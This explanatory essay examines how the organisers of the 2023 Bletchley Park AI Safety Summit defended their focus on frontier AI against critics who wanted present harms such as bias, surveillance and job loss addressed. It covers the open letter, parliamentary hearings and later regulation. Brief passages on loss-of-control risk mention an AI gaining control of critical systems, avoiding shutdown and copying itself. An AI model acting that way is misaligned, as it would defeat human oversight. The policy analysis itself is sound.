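# How the organisers of the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit answered critics who wanted present harms addressed

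## The summit, its organisers and the complaint against it

The UK government held the AI Safety Summit, an international conference on the risks of artificial intelligence, on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre in Milton Keynes. Its organisers wanted governments, companies and researchers to discuss the most powerful AI models and the disasters those models might make possible. Trade unions, human rights groups and some academics objected that AI was already harming people at work, at the bank and in their dealings with the police, and that a safety summit should address those harms.

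Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, had promised in June 2023 to hold the summit. Twenty-seven countries joined the UK, including the United States and China. All 28 and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on AI risks.

The summit's scope depended on the definition of "frontier AI". *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the event, defined the term as general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and that equal or surpass the most advanced models of the day. A model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 therefore stops counting once stronger ones overtake it. At the time, the term mainly meant large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, according to a UK government discussion paper for the summit.

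Much of the later dispute can be traced to that definition. Software that employers use to rank job applicants, or that police use to predict where crimes will happen, typically does one task. Officials called such systems "narrow AI" and included them only in the few cases where they might have dangerous capabilities. An ordinary hiring tool could treat thousands of people unfairly and still fall outside the summit's main subject. The organisers concentrated on misuse risk (people using AI to do serious harm, such as biological or cyber attacks) and loss-of-control risk (advanced systems acting against human intentions). They left bias, misinformation and job losses mainly to other processes.

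They also kept the event small, at around 100 participants. The guest list in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) has 120 bodies besides the UK government: 46 from academia and civil society, 40 companies and industry groups, 27 foreign governments and 7 international organisations. Everyone else could watch the keynote speeches online or put questions to the organisers on social media. The government also set up four official events in October with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade body techUK and the Royal Society, and promised to use the results of these events in its planning.

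### The organisers

Three people did the answering that matters here, and they held quite different jobs.

Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, was the minister responsible for the summit. On 4 September the UK government announced that she was opening formal consultation on it, a week after she had met a range of civil society groups. She was due to open and close the first day, according to the UK government's *Nations and AI experts convene for day one*, and on the second day she chaired the session for ministers from all the countries present. Her department was also responsible for domestic AI policy, including the March 2023 white paper that left AI harms to existing regulators. So when Donelan described how Britain was handling bias or automated decisions, she was talking about a policy she answered for in Parliament and had some power to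 change.

On 10 August 2023, the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced* named Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black as the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit. Clifford, an investor, was chief executive of Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body. Black was a former deputy national security adviser who had also served as the UK's "sherpa", or chief negotiator, for the G7 and G20. They had to bring countries, companies and experts together around a shared approach to AI risk.

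The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records Clifford telling MPs on 8 November that he had arrived in the department ten weeks earlier and would leave that Friday. When MPs asked about the government's wider AI policy, he suggested that Emran Mian, the senior civil servant beside him, was probably the better person to answer. Clifford is a first-hand witness to what the organisers intended and what happened in the meetings at Bletchley, but his word carries much less weight on what the government would later do about discrimination or workplace surveillance.

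Ian Hogarth, also a technology investor, was responsible for research. He had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. In June 2023, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced him as chair of a new team with an initial £100 million, reporting directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The team soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce, then the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in 2025. It was meant to let the government study advanced models itself, so that ministers need not rely on what the developers told them.

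Hogarth told TIME that he took no salary (*Ian Hogarth*, 2023). He had invested in more than 50 AI companies, so the department had to agree measures with him against conflicts of interest. In April 2023 he had also warned, in a widely read *Financial Times* essay, that the race to build "God-like" AI might in the worst case destroy humanity. Even so, he told TIME that the Taskforce would put near-term risks first. His examples were cyberattacks and the design of dangerous pathogens; a trade union would have listed different risks. Hogarth could speak with authority about what his researchers were testing and why, but he had no say over how employers, lenders or police forces used AI.

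### The open letter

On Monday 30 October, two days before the summit opened, its critics published an open letter to Sunak. Three bodies coordinated it: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns to give communities a say over data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy and free expression online.

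The announcement described the signatories in two ways. Its headline figure was more than 100 "organisations, experts and campaigners", but a few lines later it referred to more than 100 civil society organisations, and much of the press repeated that version. The first wording is safer, because individuals signed as well. The organisations included Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and the International Trade Union Confederation, whose affiliates have 191 million members. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* picked out two individuals who had been close to government. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired its AI Council. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had been interim chair of the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, until ministers disbanded the board that September.

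The signatories ran several complaints together in a page of prose. They are easier to weigh apart.

One complaint was about priorities. The signatories called the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems, meaning threats to the survival of humanity. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, made a similar point in PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit*. He said the agenda was largely about models that did not exist yet, though he also thought the organisers had widened it somewhat over the summer. Sunak had partly conceded the point about remoteness in a speech on 26 October, when he said extinction was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over". He defended the focus on the ground that the consequences would be so serious if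 it happened. The letter's description is imprecise, however, because much of what the organisers meant by misuse, such as a criminal getting help with a cyberattack, is neither existential nor especially remote.

The signatories told Sunak that tackling today's harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". If they are right, a government that learns to police biased lending systems now will also gain some of the inspectors, legal powers and habits it needs for stronger systems later. They gave no argument for this, and someone worried about AI-designed pathogens could fairly ask how regulating credit scoring would help a government deal with them.

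The signatories also objected to how people were chosen for the summit. They wrote that the "communities and workers most affected by AI" had been marginalised and that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said unions had been "denied proper representation", and there was indeed no trade union on the guest list. ARTICLE 19, a free expression group that also signed, complained of "a very few selected representatives" from civil society. "Few" is arguable, since 46 academic and civil society bodies were invited, though many of those were universities, national academies or institutes that specialise in AI risk. "Selective" seems fair, although some critics were invited, including the AI Now Institute, which signed the letter, and the Mozilla Foundation.

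UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that Clifford had written on X at the start of October that the guest list was short because the venue was small and the discussion had to stay focused. He wanted industry represented only by companies "building the most powerful models". He denied that this was a way to "pull up the drawbridge" against smaller firms, and said the point was to scrutinise the companies whose systems might be dangerous.

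The signatories saw that same choice as capture. They wrote that frontier systems came from "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules", and that a handful of big companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists. In *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, Connected by Data's version of the announcement, Adam Cantwell-Corn called the letter a challenge to the domination of AI policy by "narrow interests". The numbers support a milder version of this complaint, since companies and industry groups made up a third of the listed bodies. *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (UKTN, 2023) counted 20 of these 40 as American, and 18 of the 34 technology companies among them as large, established firms.

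Counting attendees may be the wrong way to measure influence, though. The law firm Bristows traced much of the summit's focus to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by a group that included researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and policy organisations. *Frontier AI Regulation* defined frontier AI as highly capable models that could threaten public safety. The companies that helped to frame the problem this way had some influence over the agenda before invitations went out. Their framing could still be right, since the people who build a technology are often the first to see what it might do.

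The remaining complaint was that harms already happening went unregulated. The signatories wrote that for millions of people the harms of AI "are felt in the here and now". Their examples were an algorithm that gets someone fired, a lender that profiles an applicant by identity or postcode, biometric surveillance, and "discredited" predictive policing. But the letter never uses the word "regulation". The signatories asked only for these issues to be tackled and for affected communities to have an "equal seat at the table". Some of them were more explicit elsewhere. Amnesty International wanted the summit to bring governments "closer towards regulation" that protects human rights. Civil society groups at Bletchley Park made a similar demand on the first day, in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023).

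Abby Burke, a policy manager at the Open Rights Group, said in the group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* that UK public bodies were already using AI and automated decision-making in ways "exposing citizens to error and bias on a massive scale". She gave no cases or figures in that statement, so it does not establish the scale. Most of the letter's examples could be blamed on employers, banks or technology companies, but Burke was criticising the state that was hosting the summit. Ministers could examine how their own departments made decisions without an international agreement.

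Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee that later questioned Clifford, also had doubts. He told PoliticsHome that work on global frontier risks should not detract from work on domestic problems such as bias and misinformation. The same article reported that Global Counsel, a public affairs firm, had found political, business and academic figures in the UK and elsewhere "highly critical" of the government for putting frontier AI and existential risk ahead of more immediate risks.

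That finding is weaker than it sounds. Global Counsel described what appears to be the same study in the Network Readiness Index's *Understanding Public Perception* (2023). The firm interviewed experts and opinion-formers, without saying how many, and surveyed only the general public, with 1,000 people in each of the UK, the United States and Germany. It did both between July and September, before the government had published the guest list. The interviews show that some business leaders and academics shared the campaigners' criticism, but not how common that view was among informed people. The public's main worries about generative AI, which produces text and images, were unemployment, misinformation and privacy. Those are closer to the critics' concerns than to the organisers', although the firm asked about the technology, not the summit.

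The organisers replied with three claims. They said international forums and domestic regulators were already dealing with present harms. They said frontier risks could not wait, because developers were about to release far more powerful models whose abilities nobody could predict. They also said present harms were on the agenda, since delegates at Bletchley would discuss, and did discuss, what AI was doing to society.

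## The claim that other bodies were dealing with present harms

The UK government made this reply most formally in its introduction to the summit. Officials wrote that by concentrating on misuse and loss of control they did not mean "to minimise the wider societal risks" of AI, such as misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation. They considered those risks "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's own policy.

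The organisers named four international processes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an organisation of mostly rich countries. The Global Partnership on AI was a group of governments that commissioned research on AI policy. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. The Hiroshima Process was the G7 countries' 2023 negotiation on principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Within the UK, regulators were to deal with present harms under the approach set out in the March 2023 white paper.

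Privacy does not appear in the passage, although surveillance was one of the complaints in the open letter. Officials brought up privacy when they defended the regulators, using the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, as their main example.

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, made the same case more loosely. In *Conservative AI boss on safety summit aims and risk of snubbing China* (2023), he told UKTN that frontier risks were "a piece of a puzzle". He said that many international bodies were working on other aspects of AI safety, and that the UK should not add needlessly to "an already crowded space". In *What does the future of AI look like?*, Clifford called the summit "one of many conversations to be had".

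Donelan gave the fullest version of this claim at the Brookings Institution in Washington on 13 November. In the transcript, *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (Brookings Institution, 2023), her interviewer, Chinasa Okolo, asked about the worry that existential risk was overshadowing algorithmic discrimination and election disinformation. Donelan answered that she had wanted to add to the international conversation without interfering with it, and "that's why we focused exclusively on the frontier". She called this focus "the missing piece of the puzzle", because the Hiroshima Process, the Global Partnership, the OECD and the UN had not taken it.

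Her answer shows, at most, that nobody else was concentrating on frontier AI. Other bodies may still not have been dealing adequately with everything else. Someone worried about biased lending, for example, could accept her answer and still ask who would prevent such lending.

### Whether the frontier was a gap

On 30 October, the same day as the open letter, the G7 published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct. The voluntary code is addressed to organisations developing the most advanced AI systems, including the most advanced foundation models. This scope is very nearly the summit's definition of frontier AI. Among other things, the code asks developers to check whether their models could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, have offensive cyber capabilities, or copy themselves. The same list of risks covers harmful bias, disinformation and privacy.

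So Donelan's claim depends heavily on the word "exclusively", because the G7 had covered much of the Bletchley agenda alongside present harms. This also weakens the case for dividing the work, since seven governments had just addressed both kinds of risk in one document.

Some of Britain's partners had noticed the overlap. An EU official told reporters before the summit that "with the G7 process, we were well covered". The official said another conference might not have been necessary, "but here we go and I think: why not?" PoliticsHome, which reported the briefing, also quoted an official saying that the summit added something because "it brings in new countries".

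The new countries are probably the better argument. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, said the existing forums either concentrated on other parts of AI policy or were made up of advanced economies. Nine countries at Bletchley did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership: China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. A G7 code could not commit China to anything, but China does sit in the UN and the G20, and Clifford acknowledged to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that both had taken up AI. He claimed that the summit had put AI safety at the heart of the international agenda, which is a more modest claim than Donelan's and easier to defend.

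Two later assessments support the organisers on this point. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a 2025 commentary for the London defence and security think tank RUSI, the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that Bletchley had complemented work on a much wider set of social issues at the UN, the OECD and elsewhere. He thought it would be a mistake to combine all these issues at the next summit, because this would lead to a "confused overlap between issues that are better understood separately", more friction between the people committed to each, and weaker agreements.

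His cautionary example was the Paris summit of February 2025, which France had broadened to include innovation and economic opportunity. Discussion of extreme risks nearly vanished from the main programme, and discussion of current harms was "also notably muted". This is a reason to be wary of broad agendas, but France mostly added investment, so Paris is weak evidence of how a summit would go if it gave discrimination and loss of control equal time.

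In the other assessment, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) called the summits "a distinct forum for international collaboration on AI governance" and credited them with concrete commitments from governments and companies. At least one of them, Yoshua Bengio, was not an outsider, since he chaired the scientific report that they counted among the achievements. A forum can also be distinct without having filled a gap, particularly in what they described as a crowded landscape of summits.

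### What the other bodies could do

Many organisations had discussed present harms by November 2023. Few of them could make anybody stop causing one.

| Body | Present harms within its remit | Powers in November 2023 | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Bias, privacy, jobs | Non-binding principles, agreed in 2019 | Revised the principles in May 2024 |
| Global Partnership on AI | Bias, data use, jobs | Research and advice only | Merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024 |
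| Council of Europe | Bias, privacy | None over AI specifically; its members were still negotiating a treaty | Adopted the treaty in May 2024; the UK signed that September, but it binds only states that ratify it |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Privacy, and bias where personal data is involved | Orders to stop using data; fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Ordered Serco Leisure in February 2024 to stop scanning workers' faces and fingerprints to check attendance |
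| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Discrimination | Investigations, and support for people bringing claims | Helped an Uber Eats courier who blamed face-recognition checks for losing his work; he settled in March 2024 |
| No single UK regulator | Jobs lost to automation | None | Not applicable |

The international bodies sometimes influenced national law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, notes that UK government reports drew on the OECD principles for years. But none of these bodies could give orders to a British employer or bank. For someone in Britain who had been unfairly turned down for a job, the strength of the organisers' reply therefore depended on how well British regulators could help.

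Those regulators could act on privacy, and to some extent on bias. The two cases in the table involve the sort of workplace harm that unions were complaining about, and in both a public body helped the workers under laws that predated the summit. But they are only two cases, and one depended on an individual courier being willing to bring a claim.

The organisers gave hardly any answer on jobs. When a Conservative MP raised the subject in the Commons on 9 November, Donelan agreed that AI would change the labour market. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), she said that 60% of today's jobs had not existed in 1940, and that AI would create new jobs and take over some of the paperwork in old ones. She may be right, but this is a forecast, and she did not name any body responsible for people whose jobs disappeared in the meantime.

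### The committee's questions about the regulators

In the white paper, the government had asked regulators to apply shared principles, such as safety, transparency and fairness. It had also said it expected to legislate, when parliamentary time allowed, to give regulators a duty to have "due regard" to those principles. The King's Speech of 7 November 2023, which set out the laws the government planned for the coming session, included no AI bill.

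Greg Clark's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took this up the next day. The committee's interim report in August had welcomed the government's use of existing regulators, and Clark had praised the summit as it closed. But in *Bletchley Park AI summit SITC Chair comment* (2023), he pointed out that existential risk was "just one of the 12 governance challenges" that MPs had identified, and that biased systems, faked speech and the exposure of personal data needed an urgent response.

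Mian, the official who appeared with Clifford, told the MPs that a bill was unnecessary because the government had not yet seen evidence that regulators lacked powers. The Information Commissioner had explained how data protection law applied to training and using AI, and had taken at least a couple of significant enforcement actions. The medicines regulator was working on AI in healthcare. The Competition and Markets Authority had published an initial report on large models. Mian said ministers would want to consider any gap that a regulator reported.

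Clark asked which regulator would stop deepfakes from disrupting an election. Mian said that responsibility for electoral integrity ultimately lay with the Electoral Commission. Asked whether the Commission had the powers it needed, he said that the department was still considering this for its response to the white paper consultation. Clark said it would be a "remarkable coincidence" if AI had changed so quickly and not one regulator's powers needed adjusting.

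Mian reasonably replied that the law was already changing. The Online Safety Act had passed two weeks earlier, and bills on digital markets and data protection were before Parliament. Clifford added that, outside the frontier, AI mostly changed the scale of a problem rather than its kind. We want medicines to be safe whether a person or a machine designed them, and the regulator needs new skills for that more than new powers. Clark accepted that they might be right, but said his committee thought it was "worth checking that rather than assuming it".

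One of Mian's examples, the data protection bill, was weaker than it sounded. The bill was an adaptation to new technology, but it would have given organisations more freedom to let software make important decisions about people without human involvement, rather than giving people more protection from such decisions.

Clark's most damaging evidence was about the government's own algorithms. Since 2022 public bodies had been able to publish standard reports on how they used algorithms to help make decisions, but the scheme was voluntary, the white paper had not mentioned it, and only six reports had appeared. Clark contrasted this with a draft American rule that would make federal agencies account for their use of AI in policing, immigration and housing. Mian did not dispute the number. He agreed that there was more to do on transparency, but denied that Britain had fallen behind and said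 that a regulator that was already acting did not need extra directions from ministers. In February 2024 the government made the reports compulsory for central departments, which suggests that Clark was at least partly right.

On 13 December, Donelan confirmed to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that there would be no AI bill that parliamentary session. Clark asked how a single clause requiring regulators to have regard to the government's own principles could stifle innovation. Donelan replied that regulators had to follow the law anyway and that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on only that aspect of AI. She expected a law eventually, but argued that rushing one would do more harm than good.

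Clark had been asking for a published analysis of the gaps in regulators' powers since before the summit. When another MP asked whether this work had begun, Donelan said it was at the heart of how a new central team in her department supported regulators, and that officials were in regular contact with them. Clark then asked whether she expected to publish the analysis with the response to the white paper consultation. Donelan said the response would discuss the topic and officials were looking at it all the time, but "we have not done it as formally as you are identifying". She added that an analysis done now might be out of date within months. Her department had also given £2 million to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four regulators coordinate their work.

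Her most senior civil servant, Sarah Munby, made a stronger case. She said officials were going through the regulators systematically and would act if they found clear gaps. They were mostly not finding any, she said, because British regulation tends to specify outcomes. Data protection law already requires fairness, for example, so organisations needed guidance from the Information Commissioner on how to achieve it with more complicated systems.

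Munby's account may well have been accurate, but nobody outside government could check it, and she would say only that a time might come to share more details. Some informed people also disagreed with her. In July 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute had reported that large parts of the economy, including recruitment and the running of the benefits system, were unregulated or only partly regulated for AI. Two years later Ritchie and colleagues, who work at a centre best known for research on frontier AI, argued that discrimination law needed updating.

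Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had told PoliticsHome that he wanted ministers to recognise that international cooperation and domestic policy went together: "you can't have one without the other". Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford researcher, said in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* that researchers had already developed ways to deal with the risks of existing systems, and that frontier AI "should not be used as an excuse" for failing to regulate them.

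### The benefits-fraud algorithm

The Department for Work and Pensions used machine learning to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Staff then reviewed the flagged requests. The case is a useful test of whether other bodies were dealing with present harms, because the state was using the algorithm and regulators already had powers over it.

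In January 2023, before the white paper appeared, the Information Commissioner's Office reported on an inquiry into algorithms in the welfare system. After consulting the department and 11 local councils, it had found no evidence that the algorithms harmed claimants, and it understood that a person was meaningfully involved before any final decision. In July, however, the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, warned that such algorithms might pick out vulnerable groups unfairly and that the department had limited ability to test for this.

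The department carried out a fairness analysis in February 2024 and found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of them in December, when the *Guardian* reported on documents that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained through a freedom of information request. The department said a person always made the final decision.

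A disparity in who is picked for review does not prove unlawful discrimination, and the department withheld the details that would have shown which groups fared worse. Still, the sequence is awkward for the organisers. The regulator had looked and found no harm, then an auditor raised concerns, the department ran its own test, and a charity got the results released about ten months later.

Clifford and Munby could fairly reply that the case does not reveal any missing power, since the Commissioner could already demand information and order changes. But knowledge of how the system treated different people was missing, which is why Clark's six transparency reports matter. Without a public description of an algorithm, a claimant has little reason to suspect it and a regulator has less information to work with.

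### What Parliament did afterwards

Mian had told MPs that the department hoped to respond to the white paper consultation by the end of 2023, but the response came in February 2024. According to Ritchie and colleagues, ministers accepted that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable general-purpose systems, but held that existing regulators were enough for now. They offered those regulators more guidance and money.

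Labour won the July 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By July 2025 it had not passed such a law. A law aimed at those companies would not by itself have given regulators the duty that Clark had asked about.

Parliament has since tightened the law on some present harms and loosened it on others. The data protection bill that Mian had cited lapsed when the election was called, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 revived much of it. The Act made it a crime to create sexually explicit deepfakes of adults without their consent. It also relaxed the restrictions on decisions made entirely by software, while keeping people's right to be told about such a decision, challenge it and ask for a human to review it.

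## The claim that frontier risks could not wait

The organisers' case for urgency was that somebody had to prepare for the models that companies were about to release, however well regulators were coping with bias or privacy. Clifford explained why on 8 November, when the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked him what he meant by safety.

He began with the cost of training GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had finished in the summer of 2022 at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. He said that OpenAI and others would release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times that investment, or roughly $600 million to $6 billion. He had seen no comparable moment in 12 years of investing in new technology.

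Clifford went on to say that more investment makes models more capable, but that neither governments nor developers could predict what a new model would be able to do, particularly in specific fields. A company might invest in making a model better at programming and find that the model had also become better at hacking. By default, developers would make the models available to almost anyone, including people who "may wish us harm".

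The argument depends on all of these steps. Governments could wait and prepare for dangerous models if developers could predict what their models would do, and an unexpected danger would matter less if developers sold only to customers they had checked.

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, an October 2023 paper by the Government Office for Science, supports most of this with some qualifications. It forecast that the next models would use about ten times as much computing power, which is nearer the bottom of Clifford's range than the top. It reported a clear trend of larger models doing better on tests. But it described a dispute about whether new abilities really appear without warning, since some researchers thought the models were only following instructions and matching patterns in their training data.

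Clifford did not want to leave the testing to the companies. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, but at the time it had no serious competitor. Now companies faced competition, and each month of testing would delay sales by a month. Companies also lacked the secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats needed to test for the worst cases. So on the second day of the summit, nine developers agreed with the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia that governments would test the next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release.

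Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 13 December that the next models would arrive within six months, while a British law takes about a year on average. "We did not really have a year," she said. That is a decent reason to prefer a quick voluntary agreement to a law on frontier models, but it does not justify putting off a law on present harms. Parliament could have spent a year legislating on automated hiring whatever OpenAI released in the meantime.

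In *Science and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan's speech at Guildhall*, given on the evening of the open letter, Donelan said that "science fiction is no longer fiction" and that nobody could dismiss the "countless experts" who warned of humans losing control. She was more careful two days later in *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*. She said that some risks were already harming people, while the existence of others was "more contentious and polarizing". Whether or not those other risks were real, she said, the people in the room had a duty to make sure they never materialised, and to "act now".

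Donelan cited the precedent of the Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed within two years of the discovery of the hole in the ozone layer. The comparison is weaker than she suggested, because scientists had measured the hole before governments acted, and the protocol was binding. Governments at Bletchley agreed a non-binding text, partly about dangers whose existence she had just called contentious.

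### Hogarth's case

Hogarth was uneasy about AI before he took his government job and had written about it in the *Financial Times*. He told TIME that his unease came from spending time with the people building AI companies and learning things about the future that "just weren't really visible in any public setting". When the UK government appointed him in June, he said in its announcement that AI safety had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated".

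He gave TIME a more specific example than anything in Clifford's evidence. Companies were putting enormous amounts of money into tools that help programmers, and those same tools would help people carry out cyberattacks. On this account, the risk can grow without anyone setting out to build a dangerous model. He also thought a government could do useful work cheaply. Britain could not match companies that spent $100 million on a single training run, but safety research costs far less.

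The Taskforce's progress reports of September and October 2023 were mostly about building a team to do that research. Donelan said that by the eve of the summit the Taskforce's advisers included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The Taskforce was also working with outside groups such as ARC Evals, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

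None of this was a direct reply to the critics. The essay, the June statement and the TIME interview all predate the open letter, and Hogarth was explaining why frontier research needed people and money, which is compatible with wanting more done about discrimination. Clifford made the argument from investment, and Donelan made the one from the parliamentary timetable.

### Whether urgency justified the narrow focus

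Urgency is a reason to act on frontier risks soon, but it justifies leaving out other harms only if dealing with both would use up something scarce, such as time, attention or governments' willingness to agree.

The summit could handle more than one subject at once, even though Clifford had only about ten weeks to prepare. While Sunak met a small group of allied countries and the companies to settle the testing agreement, Donelan chaired the wider meeting of ministers. The ministers could have discussed hiring software more without delaying Sunak's meeting.

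The evidence is mixed on whether ministers and civil servants could attend to both present harms and frontier risks. Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the same people had worked on the summit and on the G7's Hiroshima Process. They were clearly busy, but they had just helped to cover both subjects in the G7 code. Money was less of a constraint. Mian said the government would keep funding the Taskforce's successor at its existing level, £100 million over that financial year and the next, until the end of the decade. The forum of four digital regulators had received £2 million. Regulators have their own budgets, so the sums are not strictly comparable, but a government that could fund the Taskforce's successor at that level could probably have given the forum more.

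The organisers' best case for not waiting is that agreement might have been harder to reach later. Clifford told Greg Clark that one of the three hardest points to settle was how far bias, discrimination and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues at all. In Schneider's interview *Matt Clifford*, which the newsletter ChinaTalk published after the summit, he said the organisers had caught China at "potentially quite a narrow moment", when it felt behind in AI and was willing to talk. He doubted that Britain could have got even the thin Bletchley Declaration six months later.

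If Clifford was right, it made sense not to let the most divisive questions hold up a text that needed China's agreement. But the Declaration did mention societal harms, so some wording on them was possible. The argument also applies only to matters that needed foreign consent, and Britain could invite a trade union or check its own regulators' powers without China's agreement.

The UK's Government Office for Science also gave some support to the open letter's claim that work on today's harms would help with future ones. It wrote in its paper that the risks from future frontier models would include those "we see today", such as disinformation, fraud and biased decisions, on a larger scale. A regulator that learned to deal with biased decisions in 2023 would therefore have been preparing for some frontier risks, though probably not for those involving pathogens.

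### Speculation and the TalkTV interview

The critics had called the existential risks speculative, and the same paper partly supports them. The paper, which drew on consultation with more than 50 experts, found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat, but many experts thought this highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, a system would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. Experts' estimates of when anyone would first build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, ranged from 2025 to never.

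A small chance of an enormous disaster can deserve serious work, but it is a poor reason to say that the work cannot wait a year. Misuse is a better reason, because a model can help a criminal without being generally intelligent. The authors made much the same point when they wrote that frontier models could be risky without being AGI.

In June 2023, Clifford told the broadcaster TalkTV that cyber and biological threats "could kill many humans – not all humans", given how capable he expected models to be in two years, according to The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023). Asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said only that it was "not zero". He placed the prediction that computers would surpass human intelligence within two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum".

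The headlines were starker, and Sunak's adviser objected that they did not reflect his views, according to the IET, the British engineering institution. Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years warns Sunak adviser* quoted his follow-up on Twitter, where he wrote that the risks were real and urgent but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance". He had some reason to complain about the coverage, since Verdict also misquoted his "not zero" as "zero". Still, the alarming words were his, and although he had been describing what models might make possible, "could kill many humans" was bound to sound like a forecast of deaths.

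He also changed his emphasis. In June he said that "you can use AI today" to create recipes for biological weapons or to launch large cyberattacks. By November he was telling MPs that the risk from existing models was "relatively low", and that it was an open question whether one could help plan a biological attack from start to finish. This more careful position fits his argument better, since he was arguing about the next models. It also means that he was asking people who were already losing jobs or loans to wait because of a danger that, by his own account, had not yet arrived.

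### Trust in the messengers

The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, argued that the focus on the frontier was a distraction and that big technology companies stood to gain by "shifting attention away from their present transgressions and failings". The government's scientists shared a little of this suspicion. They wrote that many of the experts who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, and that companies' need for investment was highly likely to affect what they said in public and in private.

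The Citizens' findings were about personal and financial ties. Such ties could suggest a motive for warning about frontier AI, but they do not show that the warning was false. The distraction argument depends most on evidence that ministers dropped measures on present harms because of frontier AI, and The Citizens did not identify any such measure.

Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) published the findings on the same day as the open letter. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founders of the AI company DeepMind, had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, in 2017 and in a £130 million funding round in 2022. Google owned DeepMind, one of the companies whose models the government wanted to test. The Citizens also objected to Taskforce members who had worked at OpenAI or taken grants from funders linked to effective altruism, a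 movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has paid for much of the research on AI catastrophe.

Clifford was open about where he was going next. When an MP asked why he was not staying to work for the new institute, he said he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders". But letting national security officials examine DeepMind's unreleased models would have been an odd way to favour the company. A company might accept such scrutiny if it expected data protection enforcement otherwise, but nobody has shown that this was the choice.

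The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology did not respond to The Citizens' request for comment, but in June it had announced that Hogarth had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models (large general-purpose models) or safety tools for them. The department's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records that he sold his stakes in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, although the rules had not required it. He sold at the price on the day he became chair, so that he could not profit from later events. He kept shares in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal gain from them. The allegation of a continuing financial interest looks weak, at least in Hogarth's case.

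Clifford's interests caused more trouble later, when he was advising Keir Starmer's government. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024) notes that he sold his own shares in Faculty. Democracy for Sale's *Starmer’s top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* found that his public register left out AI interests he held through Entrepreneur First. The department replied that he had declared everything to officials and was selling holdings that fell within his duties.

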